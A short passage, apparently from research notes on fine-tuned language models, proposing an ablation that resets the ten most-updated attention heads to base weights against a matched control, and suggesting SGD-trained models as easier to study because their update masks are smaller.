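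If the same heads stood out, the next step would be to reset the top ten to their base weights in each trained model. As a control, ten other heads from the same layers, with updates of the same length, would be reset separately. If resetting the top ten removed more of the trained skill than the control did in every model, that would be good evidence that the common weights form a component. An equal loss would suggest that the common mask mainly reflects how the optimiser and the number format treat this base model.

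The search might be easier in models trained with plain SGD, because their masks are far smaller than those of AdamW models and may contain fewer useless changes. If several SGD runs concentrated their changes in the same few heads, those heads would be the obvious ones to examine first.
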